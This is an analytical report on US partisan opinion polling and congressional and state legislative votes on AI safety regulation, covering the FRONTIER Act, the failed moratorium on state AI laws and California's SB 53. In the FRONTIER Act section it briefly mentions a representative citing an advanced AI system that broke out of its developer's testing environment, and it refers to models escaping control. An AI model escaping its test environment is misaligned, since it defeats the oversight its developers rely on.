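Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, traced the change through a series of Pew surveys. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in June 2025. Among Republicans it fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, to 50 per cent. The near-identical figures for 2025 therefore reflect opposite trends in the two parties rather than a stable consensus.

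Pew's questions about trust show the lines crossing. In August 2024 and again in February 2026, when it surveyed 5,119 adults, Pew asked how much confidence people had in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the shares who answered "not too much" or "none":

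| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | More distrustful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI | 2024 | 54% | 70% | 16 | Republicans |
| US government to regulate AI | 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 | Democrats |
| US companies to develop AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 1 | Republicans |
| US companies to develop AI responsibly | 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 | Democrats |

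These figures include independents who lean towards a party. The margin of error for each party in 2026 was a little over 2 points, so sampling error can't account for that year's gaps.

The Axios Harris Poll 100 shows a similar change in the reputations of individual companies. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* reports that OpenAI's score on the poll's reputation scale was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok.

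Anthropic was an exception, with a gap of only 1 point and an overall rank of 15th, compared with 68th for OpenAI. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That dispute may have helped its standing among Democrats and hurt it among Republicans, offsetting the trend that affected its competitors, but the pollsters did not ask people for their reasons.

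Democrats' views have changed, but the change is easy to exaggerate. In a Harris survey, 35 per cent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44 per cent of Republicans. The Democratic figure and Anthropic's score are hard to reconcile with the Washington Times's claim that Democrats had almost no favourable view of AI companies.

A Fox News poll in April 2026 found a sharper divide over AI itself, with 53 per cent of Republicans viewing it favourably and 61 per cent of Democrats viewing it unfavourably. So a Republican who likes AI and a Democrat who dislikes it may well give a pollster the same answer about safety tests.

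### Does trust follow the White House?

One explanation for the reversal is that people trust AI and its regulator more when their own party holds power. This suggestion comes from Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University whose automated survey has questioned 11 Americans a day since April 2024. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) analyses answers from 8,551 people, who rated their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Average support among Republicans overtook that among Democrats in December 2024, the month after Trump won the election, and has stayed higher since. Eleven people a day is a small sample, so the exact month is less certain than the reversal.

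Pew's results on trust in the government to regulate AI fit well with the hypothesis that voters' distrust depends on which party holds the presidency. Republicans were more distrustful than Democrats under Joe Biden, a Democrat, and less distrustful under Donald Trump, a Republican. Distrust fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats, so a general turn against AI could not explain the change.

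But the answers may have little to do with AI, because Democrats who distrust the Trump administration in general will also distrust it on AI. Anderson and Bishop report a Pew survey from March 2025 that supports this reading. Only 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54 per cent trusted the European Union to do so. Among Republicans, 54 per cent trusted the United States and 33 per cent the European Union. Democrats apparently still had faith in regulation but distrusted the people who would carry it out in the United States.

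The change in trust in companies is harder to explain because no president runs them. The parties moved by 13 points relative to each other on Pew's question about companies, compared with 29 points on its question about the government. Trump's enthusiasm for AI could have affected trust in the industry. Jones offers two other explanations, that Republicans liked the growing commercial use of AI and that Elon Musk's association with it worried Democrats. Axios adds that younger voters lean left and fear for entry-level jobs. Nobody can separate these effects because they all occurred in the same two years and the data include only one change of president.

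Some evidence also goes against the hypothesis. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 per cent in 2025 to 35 per cent in 2026. Republicans remained the most trusting group, but their trust fell the most, even though Trump was in office throughout. Jones similarly found that average support for AI development rose until about April 2025 and then declined. Holding the White House may make a party's voters more trusting than their opponents without preventing a wider decline in goodwill toward AI.

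The hypothesis fits polling on policy least well. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their models for government review voluntarily. About a week later, 62 per cent of Republicans told the AI Policy Institute that they preferred mandatory review, while 24 per cent preferred voluntary review. Only 20 per cent of Republicans would bar states from regulating AI, despite the White House's campaign against state laws. Many Republicans had probably not heard the president's position, and they might move towards it if they did. So far, though, Republicans seem to trust a Republican government more on AI without adopting its policies.

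The reversal therefore doesn't mean that Democrats have turned against regulation. Most think the government has done too little, and most also doubt that it can regulate AI effectively. People who hold both views might welcome a law that sets out what companies must do, but resist one that leaves the details to Trump's appointees. Republicans might feel the same way about a future Democratic president's appointees.

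### Similar worries, with different emphases

Republicans and Democrats share many of the same worries about AI. The largest differences concern the environment and work. Annenberg asked in June and July 2026 what impact AI would have on several areas of life over the next ten years:

| Expect a negative impact on | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 |
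| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| Employment and jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 45% | 12 |
| Environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Democrats were also more likely to fear losing their job or some of their hours to AI. In Annenberg's earlier survey, in February and March, 35 per cent of them had this fear, compared with 21 per cent of Republicans. Some Democrats may also object to the people who run the industry. John Gerzema, the chief executive of The Harris Poll, says the emerging divide is over whether AI is a benefactor or a "broligarchy", a term for rule by a clique of technology billionaires.

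Republicans are more likely than Democrats to support AI measures tied to national security. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats wanted export controls to keep AI software and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. Republicans were also more likely to support government tests when the question focused on cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

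The parties differ less in their fear of the most extreme outcomes. Eichen and colleagues found that 60 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 87 per cent of Democrats and 82 per cent of Republicans agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of powerful systems. The pollsters described the risk as serious before asking for agreement, so both shares are probably too high, but respondents from both parties read the same wording.

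A bill about catastrophic risk can therefore appeal to both parties for partly different reasons. Adding job protections or environmental rules would please many Democrats, but fewer Republicans expect the problems those measures address. A bill written mainly to counter China could put off some Democrats.

### Why broad agreement may count for little

Most voters don't choose candidates on the basis of AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

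This leaves about 2 per cent who expected extinction and also put AI in their top two. They are roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction, and about the same share of all voters, 6 per cent, put AI in their top two. Rounding makes the comparison imprecise, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have had almost no effect on whether people treated it as a leading political issue. Perhaps many thought that politicians couldn't do anything about it. Others may have ticked "likely" even though extinction felt less real to them than everyday problems such as high rent.

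AI looks much more important in other poll questions. In the Fox News poll in May, 77 per cent of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But people can call any number of issues urgent when a pollster asks about them one at a time. When asked to name two issues, they have to weigh AI against prices, healthcare and immigration, which is closer to what they do when they vote.

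A senator who opposes a popular AI rule may lose few votes if few people rank AI as a top issue. Suppose that 70 per cent of a state's voters want mandatory safety tests and 6 per cent rank AI among their top two issues. If those 6 per cent hold the same views as everyone else, about 4 in every 100 voters both want tests and care a lot about AI. Some of them would never have voted for the senator anyway, and others would stay loyal because of their other top issue. A vote against testing might therefore lose the senator 1 or 2 per cent of the electorate, which is enough to lose a very close race but easy to ignore in a safe seat. Companies and donors who care intensely about the same vote may have more influence.

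Voters also see neither party as clearly better on AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken from 27 February to 3 March 2026, 57 per cent said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34 per cent said the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026). NBC News' *Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits* reports that 20 per cent thought the Republicans were better at handling AI, 19 per cent chose the Democrats and 33 per cent chose neither. The partisan advantage in Annenberg's comparison of Trump with Harris did not appear in this poll, whose question did not tie AI to two politicians whom people already loved or hated.

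AI could quickly become a more important issue to voters. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74 per cent of voters expected it to become a more important political issue, with little difference between the parties. Opinion can move fast once AI affects people's own neighbourhoods. Between Annenberg's two surveys, which questioned mostly the same people four months apart, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 per cent. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65 to 68 per cent over the same period.

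If voters paid more attention to AI safety, politicians would find it harder to ignore the majority in favour of testing. But party leaders would also have more reason to take opposite sides, and more voters would learn which side their party was on. While few voters are paying attention, legislators from both parties can still agree on a bill without either party treating it as the other's victory, but they can also quietly drop it at little risk to their seats.

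## How the US Congress divides on AI

Members of Congress are further apart on AI than voters are, at least in their public statements. Their votes are harder to interpret. On the main recorded votes involving AI in 2025, the party gap was either below 2 percentage points or above 99, and its size depended heavily on what else was being decided.

### From a joint task force to two camps

In 2024 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House appointed a task force on AI with 12 members from each party. At the end of the year it released a report with 85 recommendations. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that all 24 members had co-sponsored the ideas and that there was "a real bipartisan push to do something".

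Agreeing on recommendations is much easier than passing them into law. Nobody on the task force had to vote on a bill, decide who would pay for it or defend it against a president of their own party. The leaders had probably picked members who were willing to work together. The report therefore showed that 24 interested members could agree on a direction, but it is weaker evidence about the other 411 members of the House.

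By May 2025 the parties openly disagreed over AI. S&P Global (2025) reported that a House committee had just split along party lines on the issue, previously an area of bipartisan agreement. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that President Trump's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". Democrats have a political reason to blame Trump, but Vince Fong, a California Republican, also called the president's leadership on AI "critical".

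The most detailed data on the division come from a database that Anusha Mathur, an editor at NOTUS, compiled for an article in June 2026. She found enough public statements and proposed bills to classify about 255 of the 535 senators and representatives as generally positive towards AI, generally critical, or mixed. Of the Republicans she classified, nearly 70 per cent were positive and fewer than 15 per cent were critical. Of the Democrats, nearly 60 per cent were critical and fewer than 15 per cent were positive.

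Republican members of Congress seem keener on AI than Republican voters, only 53 per cent of whom viewed it favourably in the Fox News poll of April 2026. Democratic members seem to hold much the same views as Democratic voters, 61 per cent of whom viewed it unfavourably. The comparison is rough because Fox asked voters for their views, while Mathur inferred members' views from what they had said and done.

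### What the NOTUS database measures

Mathur usually classified members as critical if they had sponsored a bill for more safeguards or made sceptical statements about AI, and as positive if they had called for deregulation to help AI advance. She calls this method "inherently subjective". To check her classifications, she emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with theirs. Ten gave interviews and 38 others sent statements.

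Many of the replies came from worried Democratic staff, who said that "critical" oversimplified their bosses' views. Dave Min, a California Democrat, had warned at a roundtable that AI could lead to "a revolution on our hands". After Mathur's email, he sent a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation", and she moved him to the mixed group. Her count of critical Democrats fell by a dozen. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to positive.

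Those changes affected a dozen members, about 9 per cent of the 134 Democrats in the database. Without the changes, nearly 70 per cent of Democrats would have counted as critical, about the same as the share of Republicans who counted as positive. Democrats may therefore be less divided over AI than the final figures suggest, and more nervous about being labelled critical. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Mathur that the AI industry's election spending affects members of Congress. Some Democrats also worry about falling behind China.

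The database may also exaggerate how divided Congress is as a whole. Mathur could not classify the other 280 or so members, and people with strong views on AI are more likely to have talked about it.

The main problem with applying Mathur's findings to AI safety is that a member's attitude to AI is a poor guide to whether they would vote for a safety law. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, is one of her examples of a positive member because he argued for easier permits for AI infrastructure, but he could hold that view and still want safety tests for frontier models. Her example of a sceptical statement, from Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, was about the government using AI to invade people's privacy, not about catastrophic risk.

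The Republicans Mathur talked to said they wanted light regulation, but none said AI should go unregulated. Troy Downing of Montana said he wanted "a more permissive environment", and Tom McClintock of California wrote that the less government was involved, the better. Given those answers, Republicans are unlikely to support a new regulator. It is less clear whether they would support milder rules, such as requiring a company to report when it loses control of a model.

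### How the state-law moratorium passed the House

The fight over the moratorium on state AI laws began in the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 13 May 2025. Republicans had put the moratorium into the committee's part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Privacy Daily (2025) reports that Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed removing it and called it an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech". Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman, said that Congress should work in a "bipartisan way" on a single national standard.

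The House Energy and Commerce Committee rejected Pallone's amendment by 29 votes to 24 and then approved the section of the bill by the same margin, according to its *Full Committee Markup* (2025). Democrats were united against the moratorium, Inside Global Tech notes. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, later tried to remove it in the House Rules Committee but failed. Republicans softened the text by exempting state laws with criminal penalties, partly to keep laws against child sexual abuse material in force, IAPP reports.

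The full House passed the bill by 215 to 214. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025) records 215 Republicans in favour, 2 against and 1 voting "present", with all 212 Democrats against. According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no. If she had voted no and the other votes had stayed the same, the bill would have failed by 214 to 215. Republican leaders would probably have dropped the moratorium to keep her vote, since the tax cuts mattered far more to them.

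### Why the Senate removed it

Opposition grew only after the House vote, partly because few people had noticed the provision. On 27 June, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove it. The signatories came from Republican states across the country, including Alabama and Alaska, but Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) does not list the governors of Texas and Florida among them.

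The Republican governors (2025) praised the rest of the bill and endorsed Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, but said the moratorium, "one small portion of it", threatened their states' work to protect people from the misuse of AI. They objected to losing power over their own laws, and could do so without criticising the president or asking for new regulation. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that her legislature had just passed a law protecting children from AI harms and would not meet again for two years.

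Forty state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium, as did groups ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee statement from its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell.

Unlike the House, the Senate tied the moratorium to federal money, probably because its Byrd Rule allows reconciliation bills to contain only provisions on spending and revenue. Senators disagreed about how much money was involved. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that states regulating AI would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, but Cantwell said the wording put $42 billion in broadband funding at risk. Senators from rural states who believed her had a strong reason to oppose the moratorium even if they had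 no interest in AI.

The five-year compromise that Ted Cruz had negotiated with Marsha Blackburn would also have exempted some kinds of state law. According to Woolf, it collapsed after Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Woolf that "the votes weren't there", though Cruz believed they had been a few hours earlier.

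Both could be right, because Blackburn's vote may have been decisive. A tied vote defeats an amendment, so opponents of the moratorium needed 51 votes to remove it. If all 47 members on the Democratic side voted to remove it, they needed four Republicans. Woolf names Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as Republican rebels, and Blackburn would have been the fourth.

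### What the moratorium votes show

The House accepted the Senate's version of the bill on 3 July by 218 to 214, with all the Democrats and two Republicans against, and Trump signed it the next day, Inside Privacy reports. So the House voted on much the same bill with the moratorium and without it:

| Vote in 2025 | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Party gap | More in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
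| House committee: remove the moratorium (May) | 24 of 24 | 0 of 29 | 100 | Democrats |
| House: pass the budget bill with the moratorium (May) | 0 of 212 | 215 of 217 | 99.1 | Republicans |
| Senate: remove the moratorium (July) | 47 of 47 | 52 of 53 | 1.9 | Democrats |
| House: pass the budget bill without the moratorium (July) | 0 of 212 | 218 of 220 | 99.1 | Republicans |

The figures leave out the member who voted "present" and count the two independent senators as Democrats.

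Removing the moratorium did not change the party gap in the House. Members were voting on taxes, healthcare spending and Trump's main legislative goal, so a clause about AI was unlikely to decide their votes. The House vote in May is therefore weak evidence that Republicans support preemption, since nearly all of them supported the bill without it six weeks later.

The committee vote and the Senate vote are more useful to compare because both were about removing the moratorium. The gap between the parties fell from 100 points to about 2 in seven weeks. Republicans' views on AI probably didn't change that much. In the committee, a Republican who supported Pallone's amendment would have been siding with Democrats against the chairman on a party bill. Hendrix (2025) notes in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* that by July, 17 Republican governors opposed the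 moratorium and Cruz was urging the Senate to remove it.

The Senate vote is good evidence that Republican leaders could not keep their members' support for a long ban on state AI laws when there was no federal law to replace them. But only a few Republican senators are known to have opposed the moratorium before it was clearly going to fail, so the vote doesn't show how many of the other 48 or so would support a safety law.

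### Later attempts at preemption

The White House tried again in November 2025, when it pressed Congress to limit state AI laws in the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so legislators often try to attach measures to it that might fail on their own. The attempt again divided Republicans. According to Bloomberg Government, the Republican governors who criticised it included Sanders, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida. Rep. Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, and others wrote to the leaders of both parties to oppose it.

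Republicans then left the provision out, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Members never had to vote on it separately, so no party gap can be measured from roll calls for one of the most important AI fights of the year. Roll-call evidence has this weakness in general, because leaders tend to avoid votes that would divide their own party. The votes that take place can therefore make each party look more united than it is.

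Trump responded with his executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". By the end of November 2026, none of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws had become a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast. Supporters of preemption in Congress had meanwhile begun to offer federal safety regulation in return for it.

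### The FRONTIER Act

The trade first appeared in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, released in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had chaired the 2024 task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft also covered the workforce, education and research. In July they introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party.

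The bill would impose more duties on larger companies, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their risks continuously.

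The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A model must also have materially contributed to the incident by helping someone build a weapon, committing serious crimes without human oversight or escaping control. An emergency order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding.

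In return, the bill would limit what states could require of AI developers on the same subjects. Trahan's summary names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets.

In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors gave different reasons for supporting the bill. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said it would spare small companies from "unnecessary federal red tape". Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wanted to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill only a first step. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

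Three Republicans sponsored a power to halt frontier models, which is somewhat surprising because state legislators' answers in 2021 suggested that Republicans would resist giving government such powers. The preemption clause and the limits on the emergency power may have helped win their support. Houchin's comment suggests that real incidents can also change what a Republican will support. But three members are far too few to show what House Republicans in general would accept.

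### A stricter bill from Hawley and Blumenthal

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had already proposed a stronger bill in the Senate. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Developers could not release a system without taking part, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules.

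The bill, which has not become law, would make testing a condition of release instead of relying mainly on disclosure and audits. That brings it closer than the FRONTIER Act to the safety tests that large majorities of both parties' voters say they want, but also makes it harder to support for Republicans who worry about slowing American companies down.

### Why the Take It Down Act passed

Congress has shown that it can pass a rule about AI almost unanimously. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The House passed it in April 2025 by 409 to 2. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Monday, April 28th, 2025* (2025) gives the party totals, with all 202 Democrats who voted and 207 of 209 Republicans in favour:

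| 202/202 − 207/209 | = | 100% − 99.0% | = 1.0 point

Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May, days before the House passed the moratorium. Cruz, the act's main sponsor in the Senate, was promoting a strict federal duty on technology platforms at about the same time as he was trying to stop states from regulating AI. These positions can be consistent, since someone can want a few national rules against specific harms and no state rules on AI development. But his example shows that a legislator's vote for one AI law is weak evidence of how they will vote on the next.

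The act had several advantages over a safety bill. The harm was familiar, and nobody wanted to defend it. The 19th (2025) reports that Elliston Berry, a 15-year-old victim of a deepfake, campaigned for the bill, and that Melania Trump hosted a White House event to support it. The first lady's support signalled to Republicans that their party favoured it. Even so, the Senate had to pass the bill twice after Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, first introduced it in June 2024.

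A frontier safety bill deals mostly with disasters that have not happened, so its supporters cannot point to a victim like Berry. It also places its costs on a few very large companies, which can afford to fight it. The Senate's passage of the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026 fits this explanation (Steptoe, 2026). That bill would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue whoever makes or shares them, and is much closer to the Take It Down Act than to AI safety policy.

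### Why joint sponsorship rarely leads to a law

Most bills in Congress fail, including most with sponsors from both parties, so the lack of a federal AI safety law does not by itself show that the issue is unusually divisive. Sponsoring a bill demands little of a member, and one sponsor from each party is enough to call it bipartisan. The FRONTIER Act had six sponsors, while passing a bill in the House takes 218 votes if every member votes.

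Sponsors also don't control when their bills get a vote. House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as still pending. Committee chairs, who come from the majority party, decide which bills get a hearing, and party leaders decide which ones reach the floor. If a bill divides the majority party, that party's leaders may prefer not to act on it, even when enough members of both parties would vote for it.

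The president is another obstacle. When Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on AI companies. Republicans who expect a veto have little reason to annoy the president and the industry for a bill they think won't become law. If Trump changes his position, some Republicans who now seem opposed might follow him.

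The deal that brings an AI safety bill's sponsors together can also drive supporters away. The June draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought passing it as written would be worse than passing no bill because it would preempt so many state laws. Removing preemption would satisfy critics like Bullock but take away what many companies and Republicans wanted from the deal.

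In September 2026, with the election approaching, the only AI measure Congress seemed at all likely to pass concerned data centres' effect on electricity bills, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that included protections for electricity customers. At least 20 of the votes in favour must have come from the Democratic side. Electricity bills affect voters every month, which may have made it easier for senators to compromise on them than on frontier models.

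### After the November 2026 election

The Democrats' victory led Trahan to propose changes to the FRONTIER Act on 19 November, before the new Congress had met. Her new version would let stricter state laws stand and require more reporting of safety incidents. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

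The new version should be easier to pass in a Democratic House but harder to turn into law. Democrats no longer need Republican votes in the House, so they have less reason to give up state laws to win those votes. They still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. If Obernolte leaves, Republican senators will find it easier to dismiss the bill as a Democratic one. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any version that doesn't pass by early January, when the old Congress ends.

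Some bipartisan cooperation has continued. In November, George Whitesides of California, Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its more than two dozen House members plan to write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Like the 2024 task force, the caucus brings together members who already want to work on the issue, and it cannot force a House vote.

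Controls on chip exports came closest to passing in the session after the election. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 leaders of both parties in the House and Senate had agreed to put three bills restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China into the defence bill. A year earlier Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had lobbied with White House support to remove a similar measure by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. The company had since lost much of its goodwill in Congress after revelations about its dealings with China.

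The chip bills show that Republicans will sometimes restrict a leading AI company even when it has been close to Trump. These bills have two advantages that the FRONTIER Act lacks. They appeal to members who care more about competition with China than about dangerous models, and they can be included in the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. But members will vote on the defence bill as a whole, so even if the chip controls become law, the final vote won't show how far the parties differ on them.

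## How state legislatures have voted on AI safety laws

Three states require developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. California passed its law in September 2025, New York's governor signed one that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026. These votes are easier to interpret than most of those in Congress because the bills dealt almost entirely with AI safety. The results still differed widely. No Republican in the Illinois House voted against that state's bill, whereas most Republicans in the California Senate had probably opposed a milder one eight months earlier.

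### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote California's first frontier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have made companies test their models and publish safety protocols to keep people from using AI to wipe out the electric grid or help build chemical weapons, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

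All four sponsors were Democrats. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) records that the California Senate first passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 to 1, with seven senators not voting. Democrats held exactly 32 of the 40 seats, so every Democrat could have voted yes without any Republican joining them. Bills in California need a majority of all members to pass, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

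The decisive disagreement over California's SB 1047 was among Democrats. Both chambers passed a final version in August 2024, although Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress publicly opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. Democrats held more than the two thirds of seats in each chamber needed to override the veto, but they did not override it.

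Newsom did not reject regulation altogether. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) recounts that after the veto he convened a working group to design a framework for frontier models. In his veto message, which the committee quotes elsewhere, he objected to a solution not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The working group's leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. In its final report, in June 2025, the group recommended a "trust, but verify" approach but endorsed no particular bill, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office.

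### How SB 53 lost Republican votes and won Newsom's signature

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much smaller at first. The Senate passed it in May 2025 by 37 to 0. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists all ten Republican senators as voting yes and three Democrats as not voting.

But those senators voted on a different text from the one that became law. That summer the bill was still titled "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers" (FastDemocracy, *CalCompute*, 2025). It mainly covered protections for employees who report dangers and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Wiener added the transparency requirements in July, after the working group reported.

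Opposition then appeared gradually. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists no votes against the bill in its Assembly committees in July, one in late August and one more on 11 September. The full Assembly passed it the next day by 59 to 7, with 14 members not voting, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8. At least five of the eight senators who voted no in September had voted for the earlier version, because only three senators had missed the vote in May. If all eight were Republicans, as seems likely, then all eight had voted for the earlier version.

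The final law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and give whistleblowers an anonymous channel. Companies that fail to report can face fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. He presented it as a way to "boost innovation and protect public safety" in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). A Democrat worried about driving companies out of California could accept that description.

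### What the changes bought

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care, its shutdown requirement and its outside audits. A developer could satisfy most of the new bill by writing down what it does about catastrophic risk, doing it, and telling the state when something goes wrong. The committee called the bill "narrower than its predecessor" and "light-touch". SB 1047 had applied to any company that spent enough on training a model, but Wiener limited SB 53's heavier duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempted most start-ups from them.

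These changes helped most with the industry and the governor. SB 1047 had been "wildly controversial" among technology companies, but at least part of the industry accepted SB 53, according to Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. A few legislators who had voted against SB 1047 also supported the new bill. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists Republicans Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez and Democrat Jacqui Irwin among the Assembly members in favour.

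It is hard to say which change mattered most, because liability, thresholds and audits all changed at once. Newsom also now had a report from his own experts to point to, and the federal moratorium on state AI laws had just failed, which removed one reason to wait for Congress. The strongest evidence, from later laws, suggests that liability did more than audits to break up the coalition behind SB 1047. Illinois put audits back in its law and most Republicans still voted for it, while none of the three states has enacted anything like SB 1047's duty of care. However, no legislature has voted on liability and audits separately.

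The changes did not persuade most Republican senators in California. In May they had supported whistleblower protections and a public computing plan, but in September they apparently would not support mandatory disclosure. This is a little surprising, because the 2021 survey of state legislators suggested that Republicans would accept disclosure more readily than a larger role for government. White House advisers backed the moratorium between the two votes, so some Republicans may have been following their party's leaders. Others may have disliked new duties for companies.

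### New York's RAISE Act

Two Democrats, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both chambers passed it by large majorities in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it to follow California's SB 53 more closely. The German Marshall Fund calls the amended law "almost identical" to SB 53, except in which companies it applies to, how the state enforces it and how it treats whistleblowers.

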